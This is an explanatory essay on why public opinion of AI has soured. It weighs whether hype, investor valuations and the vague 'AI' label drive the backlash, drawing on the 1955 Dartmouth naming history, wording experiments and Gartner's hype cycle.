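# Public backlash against AI as a marketing brand: how hype, valuations and vague terminology shape opinion

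## The argument that AI hype breeds hostility

Public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) has soured while the industry has boomed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that negative views of AI in YouGov surveys rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026. One popular explanation is that "AI" has become a bad brand. On this account, companies put the name on all sorts of products because investors like it, the products disappoint, and their users turn against everything called AI, including things that work.

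A graduation ceremony in Arizona shows the kind of reaction this argument describes. On May 15, 2026, Glendale Community College, outside Phoenix, used software instead of a person to read out its graduates' names. The software got some names wrong and skipped dozens of others, and the ceremony stopped. "We're using a new AI system as our reader," the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, told the crowd, and NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) describes the loud boos that followed. PC Gamer blamed an apparent timing error, which sounds like something that could happen with any automatic announcer. The college declined to tell Phoenix New Times which company had supplied the system, so the audience had no product or company to be angry with, only "AI". One person online wondered how people could trust AI with essays and driving cars when "it can't read a list". The comment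 treats a name reader, a chatbot and a driverless car as the same thing, though they have very little in common besides the label "AI".

Still, some of the anger was clearly about the college. Other commenters called the decision cheap and lazy, and pointed out that students there generally can't use AI in their own work. A crowd that had just lost its moment on stage might have booed "a new computer system" just as loudly. Video of the event can't settle that, but an experiment that changed only the label could.

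### What people dislike when they dislike AI

A brand is a name that carries expectations and feelings from one product to another. Most brands have an owner, who loses money if the name goes on something shoddy, but nobody owns "AI". Any company can attach the AI label (the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence", whatever the underlying technology) to a toaster or a hiring tool. If the product is useless, most of the damage to the name falls on other sellers, just as one boat's overfishing mostly harms other boats.

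An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, and it may not match what the person does. The technology journalist Nilay Patel, whose essay Willison (2026) recommends, set out to explain why the public dislikes AI even as use of ChatGPT soars. Fortune (2026) likewise described college students' attitudes to AI as seemingly paradoxical. A backlash is a rise in negative attitudes together with action on them, such as boycotts, protest or votes. Booing a speech barely qualifies. A better example is the record number of data centres that developers cancelled amid local resistance in the first quarter of 2026, which Axios reports using data from the research service Heatmap Pro.

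Hostility to AI as a brand is easy to confuse with dislike of a product, a company or the technology itself. Someone who stopped reading Google's AI search answers after they suggested putting glue in pizza disliked a product. The artists who attacked Adobe for its ambiguous statements about training AI on customers' artwork disliked a company, and a rival promptly advertised that its own software was not a trick to get at people's files. A person can also dislike the technology even when it works. Chad Whitacre, an open-source developer, quit the industry in 2026 and called AI "the last straw". He had spent three twelve-hour days with a coding assistant and found it intoxicating, and he was bothered partly because the tool worked.

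Disliking a name is stranger than any of these. It means a person would react differently to the same thing if someone called it "autocomplete" or "software". The brand argument is essentially a claim about the name, and an ordinary opinion poll can't test it directly, because a question about how people feel about AI has to use the word.

### The five links

Laid out in order, the argument has five steps, and each one implies something that researchers can check.

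1. A vague name goes on many products. The linguist Emily Bender has made this point for years. Lumping diverse technologies under one umbrella, Bender (2026) writes, is part of the marketing pitch, because it suggests that a single piece of technology can fold proteins, play chess and translate between languages. Even the US Federal Trade Commission has called AI "a marketing term", as the AI Now Institute notes. If this link holds, different people should mean different things by "AI", and sellers should use the label for products that share no technology.

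2. Investors reward the name. A company's valuation is what investors take it to be worth, and it rests on expected future earnings, which nobody can observe yet. A fashionable name can therefore move it. If this link holds, a company that adopts the label should gain in value even when its products stay the same.

3. Expectations rise. Hype means public claims about a technology that run ahead of what anyone can show it to do at the time. The sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that AI hype works through fear of missing out: the manager fears competitors, the teacher fears failing the students, the worker fears looking slow. If this link holds, people who see the label on a product should expect more from it than people who see the same product without the label.

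4. Products fall short. The gap between promise and performance is what matters here, so a modest product that its maker describes modestly should escape. Disappointment should be worst where the claims were largest.

5. People blame "AI" as a whole. Psychologists and marketing researchers call this spillover, the spread of a judgement from one product to others that share its name or category. If it happens, a bad experience with a chatbot should lower a person's opinion of, say, AI in medical imaging, and a product that drops the label should escape some of the hostility.

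Any one of these could be true without the others. Investors might pay for the label while shoppers ignore it, or products might disappoint people who then blame only the maker. The public could also turn against AI without any help from the stock market, but investors' money explains why companies keep using a name that puts customers off. If the label adds more to the share price than it costs in sales, a sensible executive keeps it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) identifies a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the AI laboratories may have to work hard to turn AI haters into customers once they sell their own shares to the public.

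### Who makes the argument

*Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, a 2024 essay by the academics David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks, comes closest to telling the whole story from hype to backlash. Widder and Hicks describe companies that added "AI" to their names to "juice their stock prices", and others whose shares rose after they mentioned it on earnings calls. McKinsey put the possible gains from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) at $2.6 to $4.4 trillion, and also sold advice on how to obtain them. But chatbots stated falsehoods with confidence, and in many cases they failed to automate the work that chief executives had said they would. By mid-2024 the venture capital firm Sequoia was asking where the revenue was, and at least one company had begun to advertise a product as "100% LLM-free", meaning that it contained no large language model.

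Their account adds a step to the simple chain. Promoters present a technology as inevitable so that customers will rebuild their offices and systems around it, and by the time anyone notices that it works badly, removing it is expensive. IBM did this with its early computers, re-engineering workplaces to fit the machines. Employees can't return bad software that their employer has built the office around, so it very likely causes more resentment than a bad phone, which a shopper can return.

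Financially, events have not followed the essay's title. Investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $965 billion in May 2026, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). That is about twenty times a year's revenue, but the valuation does not appear to be hype alone. By August the annual rate had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, and strong demand for coding tools drove much of the growth. So at least some of the products sell very well, and hostility has grown without a collapse in AI valuations to trigger it.

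The programmer Stephen Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, puts more weight on the claims themselves. Diehl sees no demonstrable path from current systems to "building god", curing all diseases or achieving immortality, and argues that such talk makes the industry's modest and realistic claims harder to believe. Soaring valuations and frantic funding rounds remind Diehl of the dot-com boom, and add to the suspicion that financial engineering drives the whole project. Diehl adds that people remember how the grand promises of social media, cryptocurrency, the metaverse and the gig economy turned out. This complicates the brand argument, because if AI merely inherited its bad reputation from tech, renaming it wouldn't help much.

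Diehl is also more willing than most AI critics to criticise other critics. People who say AI has "no uses" ignore the programmers who use it daily and the office workers who draft reports with it, and Diehl thinks this weakens the rest of their case. Anyone who believes AI has no uses has also skipped the fourth link, because people have to try a product before it can disappoint them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, is probably the best known of these critics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, and soon afterwards talked of a bubble. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented that summer's backlash as validation of what Marcus had said for years. In *The growing AI backlash*, Marcus mentions the unreliability of AI products only in a brief parenthesis.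 Nearly everything else in the piece is about harm: damage to schools, surveillance, disinformation, cybercrime, fake pornography, biased hiring, inequality, and data centres that hurt the environment and might cause a recession. Marcus grants that generative AI has clear value in coding and a handful of other areas, and blames much of the harm on a lack of regulation and on people who keep the gains and leave society with the damage.

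Only a small part of this theory of backlash is about hype. People angered by a convincing forged video, for example, are not reacting to AI that fell short of expectations. Marcus supports the theory with examples of public anger, such as the QuitGPT movement, but these can show that a backlash exists without showing what caused it.

### Disappointment or threat

Diehl complains that the industry's claims are absurd, but also that companies took artists' work without permission and now threaten to automate the artists' jobs. These complaints are in tension, because if the claims are absurd, the artists' jobs should be fairly safe. The same tension appears throughout the public argument about AI, and it splits the hype explanation into two versions.

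In the disappointment version, people hear the promises, try the products and stop believing. They complain that AI makes things up, that it can't read a list and that nobody needed it. In the threat version, people believe the promises, which they take to mean that machines will replace them, and they complain about jobs and about who gets rich. The marketing has succeeded here in a way, because the public accepts its description of the product but hates what it describes. A Scroll.in writer, discussing Bender and Hanna's book on AI hype, says the term "AI" calls up "a utopia of leisure or a dystopia of servitude", depending on one's point of view.

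The Glendale ceremony fits the disappointment explanation better, but one held a week earlier at the University of Central Florida suggests that graduates felt threatened. Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told arts and humanities graduates there that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and the crowd booed, according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*. Somebody yelled "AI SUCKS!", which fits either explanation. The graduates then cheered when Caulfield remarked that only a few years ago AI was not a factor in people's lives, which is stronger evidence that they felt threatened. Madison Fuentes, who had just finished a degree in creative writing, told News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) that students know AI exists and struggle with the fact that it's taking away job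 opportunities. Kareen Gill, a graduate of another university, told NPR that AI had seemed exciting at first, when it could write an essay for you, but that students now didn't want it "messing with our job prospects". Neither said that AI doesn't work. These are a few young people about to look for jobs, many of them in creative fields, so their views don't show what the country thinks, but their complaints are the ones the threat explanation predicts.

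Politicians and investors have mostly taken up the threat version of the argument, and they blame the executives. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), senators and representatives say that AI leaders swing between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fuelling negative public views of AI. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level jobs. By the summer of 2026 he and other executives had softened their tone. In *美国科技巨头态度突变* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, the economist David Autor suggests that they may have realised it is bad business to tell people your product will wreck the economy.

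Amodei's reply points back towards disappointment. The most accurate criticism of AI companies, Amodei wrote, is that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". An advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer would strike most people as deceptive, and "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer", as Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes the post. (Amodei also thinks the underlying trouble is an old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry, which is a rival explanation and not a version of this one.)

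The two versions disagree most about the effect of better technology. If disappointment drives the hostility, products that work as promised should reduce it. But if people are hostile because they feel threatened, better products should make it worse, because each success makes it more believable that AI will replace them. A cure for cancer might win over someone tired of empty promises, but it would do less to reassure a creative writing graduate, who might reasonably conclude that a machine able to cure cancer could also write a novel.

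Some critics of hype think that people who fear AI have believed the same sales claims as people who are excited about it. Vice turned to Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, for an episode on "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a seller's claims and turns them into warnings. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* calls fears of AI takeover and mass job loss symptoms of the hype.

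This argument is a little too quick, at least about jobs. Widder and Hicks point out that workers can face stagnant wages or pay cuts because of the threat of replacement by "poor facsimiles of themselves", even if the threat is empty. Workers can have reason to worry if their boss believes the software is good, even if they don't believe it themselves. So a complaint about jobs doesn't show that the person complaining has accepted the hype. To find out whether they have, a survey would have to ask people what they think AI can do, as well as whether they worry about work.

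## What the name "artificial intelligence" covers and suggests

The name "artificial intelligence" is older than nearly everything now sold under it. In August 1955 four researchers sought funding for ten men to spend two months on a summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), started from the conjecture that scientists could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

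McCarthy later gave several explanations for choosing the name. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled editing an earlier volume of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. They settled on *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field, he said he had also wanted to escape "cybernetics", the study of control by feedback that Norbert Wiener had founded. He thought its approach was misguided and didn't want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), his explanation was simply "I had to call it something". He also had a vague feeling that he had heard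 the phrase before, but never traced it. These are memories from decades later, and McCarthy warned in 1987 that he had checked no documents.

McCarthy's choice of name in 1955 had something in common with branding, although nobody was selling a product. He gave up a modest name that had attracted the wrong contributors, picked a bolder one, and distanced it from a rival. The summer project itself achieved little. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the organisers had asked for, most participants came for short visits, and McCarthy remembered no real joint work. He still thought that naming the subject had helped him and Minsky in 1958, when they asked Jerry Wiesner of MIT for an AI laboratory and were met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". The oral history suggests that Wiesner was enthusiastic at least partly because he had already promised to support six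 graduate students in mathematics and didn't know what to do with them.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had the most advanced program at Dartmouth, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. Companies probably wouldn't use that phrase to sell washing machines.

### Four products under one label

The proposal listed seven topics, including language, "neuron nets", ways to measure the size of a calculation, and the role of randomness in creativity. Their common goal was to make machines intelligent. McCarthy related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defined the field for lay readers as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. This definition doesn't specify a method, so the label can end up on products that work in very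 different ways, such as a chatbot, a spam filter, a driverless car and a washing machine with an "AI" icon on its control panel.

A simple spam filter counts words. Suppose "lottery" appears in 5% of junk messages and in 0.05% of ordinary ones. A message containing the word is then a hundred times more likely to be junk, relative to ordinary mail, than it was before the filter looked. The filter does this for every word and multiplies the results together:

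odds of junk, given the words = odds of junk beforehand × (share of junk containing word 1 ÷ share of ordinary mail containing word 1) × the same ratio for word 2, and so on.

If the final figure is high enough, the message goes into the junk folder. (Modern filters add other methods, but this one works surprisingly well.)

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that performs a very long series of multiplications and additions using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust them further so that the answers please human raters or pass automatic checks. When someone types a question, the program produces its reply one small piece at a time.

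A driverless car combines several systems. Neural networks use readings from cameras and other sensors to estimate where things are and where they will move next. Planning software compares possible paths. Control software then steers and brakes, measuring many times a second how far the car has strayed from the chosen path and correcting for it.

The washing machine probably has a sensor for the weight of the clothes, and perhaps another for the cloudiness of the water, and it adjusts the water and washing time to suit. Its engineers may have trained a small model on thousands of test washes or written a table of rules, and the buyer can't tell which from the icon. Japanese manufacturers sold machines with similar abilities around 1990, when the fashionable term was "fuzzy logic".

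The chatbot, the filter and the car's vision system all use machine learning, meaning they contain numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. The chatbot and the car also both use neural networks. The washing machine may use no machine learning at all. It most resembles the part of the car that measures an error and corrects it. This is feedback, the central idea of cybernetics, so the "AI" label on the washing machine may refer to what McCarthy invented the name to avoid.

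People can learn very little about one product sold as AI from another, which is the important point for the brand argument. A chatbot that invents a court case gives no reason to doubt a spam filter, and a washing machine that shrinks a jumper is no evidence about a car's brakes. These four examples can't show how often sellers stretch the label, but they show that it hardly limits what can be sold under it.

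### How successful techniques lose the name

Hardly anyone calls a spam filter AI any more. Researchers call this the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a technique as intelligent once it works reliably and start regarding it as ordinary software. A popular version of a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had won by brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI and are now standard software features. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that the field's successes become part of other fields, leaving AI researchers with the failures.

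People may have good reasons for changing their minds about which tasks require intelligence. Before anyone built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that beating a champion required something like general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which gave people a good reason to think less of chess as a test of intelligence.

Whatever the reason, the effect is bad for a brand. If, say, six of ten AI techniques come to work well and lose the label, a person who judges AI by what still goes by that name sees only the four that failed. The name could keep a bad reputation for decades even while the technology did rather well.

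The idea that technology stops being called AI once it works calls for some caution, because much of the evidence comes from anecdotes told by AI researchers, who would naturally like credit for things that work. The effect also seems weaker now, since chatbots are among the most popular software ever made and people still call them AI. The washing machine is an opposite case, in which a manufacturer applies the label to an old technique because the label is in fashion.

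### Whether the name is a sales device

Doubts about the name's breadth date back about fifty years. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He was sympathetic to AI as a tool for scientific investigation, but the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) quotes his doubt that AI was valid "as an integrated field of research". McCarthy (1973) replied in *Outline of Debate Presentation* that the field's subject was intellectual mechanisms, studied apart from their applications and from how humans or animals carry them out. He complained that Lighthill hadn't acknowledged this view, even to refute it.

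Among today's critics, Bender and Hanna argue that the umbrella name is part of the sales pitch, because one product's success makes the others more credible. In a backlash, the same spillover would hurt sellers, as one product's failure would make the others less credible. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman says that even a fierce argument about whether AI is good or bad treats it as a single thing, which helps the people raising money for it.

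Some critics also cite the term's history. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI* calls it a "term of distraction, not clarity" that McCarthy coined to keep Wiener away and to advertise a conference. This is only half fair, because McCarthy did want to avoid Wiener, but he was writing to a charitable foundation about a small group of scientists who already knew what the subject was. In any case, the term's origin doesn't settle what it means now.

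Defenders of the name can point out that scientists often use broad names. Biology includes both bacteria and whales, and medicine includes both vaccines and hip replacements. "Oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-maker" because Antoine Lavoisier wrongly thought all acids contained it, but the name misleads nobody today. Usage determines what a name means, and the meaning of "AI" has already moved a long way from McCarthy's. He emphasised logic, while Wiener's interests were closer to statistics and pattern recognition. The computer scientist Michael Jordan wrote in 2018, in a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, that Wiener's agenda had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

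This argument defends "artificial intelligence" well as the name of a university department, but less well as a label on a kettle. Every kettle relies on physics, but no manufacturer prints "physics" on the box to charge more for it. The comparison with oxygen is also imperfect, because hardly anyone notices the Greek roots of "oxygen", whereas "intelligence" is an everyday word that people use about each other. Several researchers have run experiments to test whether people still think of that everyday meaning when they hear "AI".

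### What people picture

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to finish the sentence "AI is like ...". They recruited 12,933 people, about a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and got 11,790 usable answers. They sorted the answers into 20 groups, partly by software and partly by hand.

No single picture of AI dominated. The two largest groups, at about 10% each, compared it to a tool and a brain. Another 9% compared it to a search engine, and 8% each chose an assistant and a robot. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared it to a thief. One participant called it "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted". These answers fit the first step of the brand argument well, since people mean different things by "AI" and a sizeable minority seem to associate it with intelligence.

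People's pictures of AI also changed over the period. The share of answers that treated AI as human-like rose by 34% and a score for warmth rose by 41%, while a score for competence fell by 8%. The researchers calculated these scores with software that measured how close each answer was to lists of warm or competent words. Because the scores run from −1 to 1, percentage changes are hard to interpret, and the 41% rise may be a small shift. The sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but it was not a probability sample, because it came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys.

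The increase in warmth is unexpected if the name was losing goodwill, but the data stop in August 2024 and much of the hostility may be more recent. The fall in perceived competence is a little more consistent with disappointment. People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who described AI as a "thief" tended to trust it less, but those who already distrust AI are presumably more likely to choose that metaphor.

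### Changing only the word

Experiments that change only the name give better evidence of cause and effect. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two, both run before ChatGPT existed. All the participants were recruited through Prolific, and most were British.

In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated whatever it brought to mind on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, against 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". The difference between 4.01 and 3.44 is more than one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which is large for a change of wording. People also attributed more human qualities to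 "artificial intelligence" than to any other term, although its score of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale.

Langer and colleagues suggest that companies may like to claim they use AI because the term conveys complexity and potential. But "computer" (4.23) and "computer program" (4.10) scored slightly higher for competence than "artificial intelligence", though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One of the questions asked whether the thing could be used flexibly for various tasks, which may have raised the score for "computer". When the researchers asked whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no detectable difference.

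In the second experiment, 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system uses records of past breakdowns to assign Chris a machine part to check. In the other, a system judges Chris's performance at a call centre by analysing the content and tone of phone calls. The researchers changed only the name of the system, except that some participants read about a human manager instead. Between 40 and 48 people read each combination and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

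| Who or what decides | Trust in judging Chris's calls | Fairness of judging Chris's calls | Trust in assigning machine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 |

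For judging calls, "artificial intelligence" came last on both trust and fairness. On trust, it scored 1.2 points below "sophisticated statistical model" (about one standard deviation) and 0.6 below "algorithm" (about half of one). These are sizeable effects for a single phrase, but the first is harder to interpret because "sophisticated" is a compliment and none of the other terms included one. "Sophisticated statistical model" also came last for assigning machine checks.

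The comparison with "computer program" matters most for the brand argument, because a seller avoiding "AI" would most naturally write "a computer program" or "software". The difference in trust was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. If that holds outside the experiment, a plainer name for the software at Glendale would have made little difference to the booing.

The system's task mattered more than its name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.5 points higher when it assigned machine checks than when it judged a person, about twice the largest gap between any two terms. These readers disliked the idea of the system marking Chris's phone calls, even though they had never used it and so couldn't have been disappointed by it. Their reaction looks more like a backlash driven by threat than one driven by disappointment. However, the system was imaginary, and ratings of a four-sentence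 story may not predict what people do about a real one.

### Changing the words around it

Besides the name, many critics object to a whole vocabulary used for AI, such as the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, which Bender has criticised for suggesting that the software perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this objection on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages of edited news articles and company explainers. Half of the main packets described AI in human terms and the other half avoided them. In a sentence about what nobody fully understands, for example, the first version had "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the second had "the mechanisms behind them".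 Some packets were about large language models and others about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix or Amazon.

The researchers compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny. The thirteen outcomes included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it is good for society. With both technologies combined, twelve results favoured no difference between the human-like and the plain wording, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, only the result on whether AI will match human teachers weakly favoured a difference.

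This result weakens the idea that careless wording misleads the public, but it doesn't rule out that the name itself is misleading. Both versions kept the term "AI", so the experiment tested only the language around it. The participants had also lived through more than three years of headlines about chatbots, so one more article may have had little room to change their views. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up over time.

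A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society did worsen, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if it had changed than if it hadn't. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and reading three alarming articles may have shown them which answers were expected. Even so, the evidence favoured little or no change in their views on whether AI will replace human workers.

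## Hype cycles and the AI winters

The brand argument depends on expectations rising before they fall, because products can only disappoint people who expected something of them. This has already happened to AI. Researchers and companies made large promises in the 1950s, the 1960s and the 1980s, broke many of them, and lost much of their funding. Such a period, when funding for AI research and interest in it shrink after a boom, is called an AI winter. People who expect the present boom to end the same way often cite these winters, along with a diagram of the hype cycle.

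### The five phases of Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as a diagram that plots expectations of a technology against time. The line climbs steeply, drops almost as steeply, and then rises slowly to a level below its peak. Fenn divided it into five phases, which 3D printing fits better than most technologies do.

In Gartner's hype cycle, the "innovation trigger" is a breakthrough or launch that gets people talking. For 3D printing, a key patent expired in 2009 and hobbyists began to sell cheap machines. At the "peak of inflated expectations", more people use the technology but there is still "more hype than proof" that it can do what they need. Around 2013 commentators were predicting a printer in every home, and President Obama praised the technology in his State of the Union address. In the "trough of disillusionment",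 the excitement fades and early buyers report poor performance and low returns. Most households did not need many small plastic objects, and shares in 3D Systems, a leading manufacturer, lost more than 90% of their value between early 2014 and early 2016. On the "slope of enlightenment", companies work out what the technology is good for. For 3D printing, this included hearing-aid shells and moulds for dental aligners. On the "plateau of productivity", mainstream buyers use the technology routinely.

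Fenn and a colleague, Mark Raskino, later explained the shape as the sum of two simpler curves:

expectations at a given time = hype at that time + maturity at that time

Hype follows a bell-shaped curve, rising and then falling back to nothing. Maturity, meaning how well the technology actually works, follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A trough in expectations appears only if hype at some point falls faster than maturity rises. If a technology matures quickly, its growing usefulness can offset the fading excitement, so expectations never dip. If it never matures, expectations fall and don't recover. The formula therefore allows several shapes, though Gartner's chart shows only the one with a trough and a recovery.

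It is also unclear what the curve measures. Early versions labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and later ones "expectations", but people may talk constantly about a technology and expect nothing good from it. Neither has a standard unit, so analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the curve. According to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, the firm produces more than 130 of these charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations.

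### Whether technologies follow the curve

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts of emerging technologies since 2000. More than 200 technologies had appeared on them, over 50 of them for only a single year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had followed the whole curve even roughly. The charts had also missed the early years of most of the period's important technologies. This test is a little harsh, because a technology can leave one chart by moving to another or changing its name. Still, if technologies normally followed the curve, Mullany should have found more than a handful of examples among 200.

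In 2024 The Economist estimated from its own count that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never come out. If both figures describe the same group of technologies, the fifth that recovered are the other four in ten, so about half of all the technologies entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5) and the rest never did. These rough estimates cast doubt on two common predictions about AI, that hype must lead to a crash and that a crash is only a stage on the way to success.

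The model has also done poorly in academic tests. In 2010, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer criticised its theory and its fit to the data. Six years later, Steinert and Ozgur Dedehayir searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had followed the curve, and found records that did not match it. They thought hype, disappointment and recovery were worth studying, but not necessarily with this model. In 2013, Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found the pattern of hype varied a lot between them.

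Tomoya Akiyama and colleagues argued in 2026 that social dynamics alone can produce the entire hype cycle curve, including the upward slope at the end. If they are right, a fall or recovery in expectations does not show whether a technology has failed or improved.

### Where generative AI sits

Gartner put generative AI in the trough of disillusionment in 2025, according to BigDATAwire (2025). Organisations had spent an average of about $1.9 million on generative AI, but fewer than 30% of their AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. Only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI, so the disappointment was partly due to companies' own data. The speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says AI moved along the curve quickly partly because investors had put so much money into it.

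For 2026, Gartner assessed 30 generative AI technologies and placed none on the "plateau of productivity", according to Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site Digital Today. Applications such as coding assistants and video generators were on the "slope of enlightenment", the stage before it. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicted that these applications, and assistants such as ChatGPT, would reach the plateau soon. It also predicted that at least half of generative AI projects would overrun their budgets through 2028. In October, Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. More than 60% expected to have them within two years, but Gartner expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

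Companies' own reports are even more negative. Moore (2026) reports in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that only 3% of organisations told Gartner they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. This is evidence of disappointment, but the figure depends heavily on the goals. A company that hoped to save 30% and saved 15% has missed its target but might still be pleased with the software. Gartner also sells advice on avoiding such failures, so it benefits when clients are both excited and nervous about AI.

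All of these figures describe corporate buyers, who mostly complain about cost and returns. The hype cycle curve doesn't represent the hostility in opinion polls well. A graduate who boos AI because it might take their job expects it to be powerful, so they would belong near the peak, where their hostility would be counted as enthusiasm.

### How promises become obligations

In Gartner's curve, expectations are mainly a reaction to a technology, whereas van Lente and other sociologists hold that expectations also help produce it. In research he began in the early 1990s, van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers say that their field could deliver something valuable, and a funder accepts this and pays. The promise then appears in contracts, budgets and timetables, and other laboratories and companies join in because they fear being left behind. By this point people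 have agreed to deliver what began as a hopeful guess, so if they fail, they have broken an agreement as well as been wrong.

In a 2006 review of research on technological expectations, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente called expectations "performative", meaning that they help bring about the future they describe. Promises attract money, give researchers a common target, and help persuade outsiders that a field deserves support. This makes hype harder to condemn outright, since a project that described its prospects modestly might never get a grant. Sociologists have also noticed that people at some distance from the research tend to be more certain of a technology's future than the researchers themselves.

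The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described how promises escalated in American AI around 1970, when the main funder was the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. He said that his colleagues' first promises to the agency were much too optimistic, and that what they delivered "stopped considerably short of that". They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more.

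DARPA's speech understanding programme, which began in 1971, shows how a funder can feel cheated even when a project does fairly well. The agency hoped to let pilots command their aircraft by voice. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about a thousand words, which came close to the programme's written targets. But it relied partly on built-in knowledge of which sentences a speaker might say, so a pilot would have had to stick to the expected word orders. DARPA felt that the researchers had duped it and ended a contract worth $3 million a year. Commercial speech recognition later used techniques that the Carnegie Mellon team had developed.

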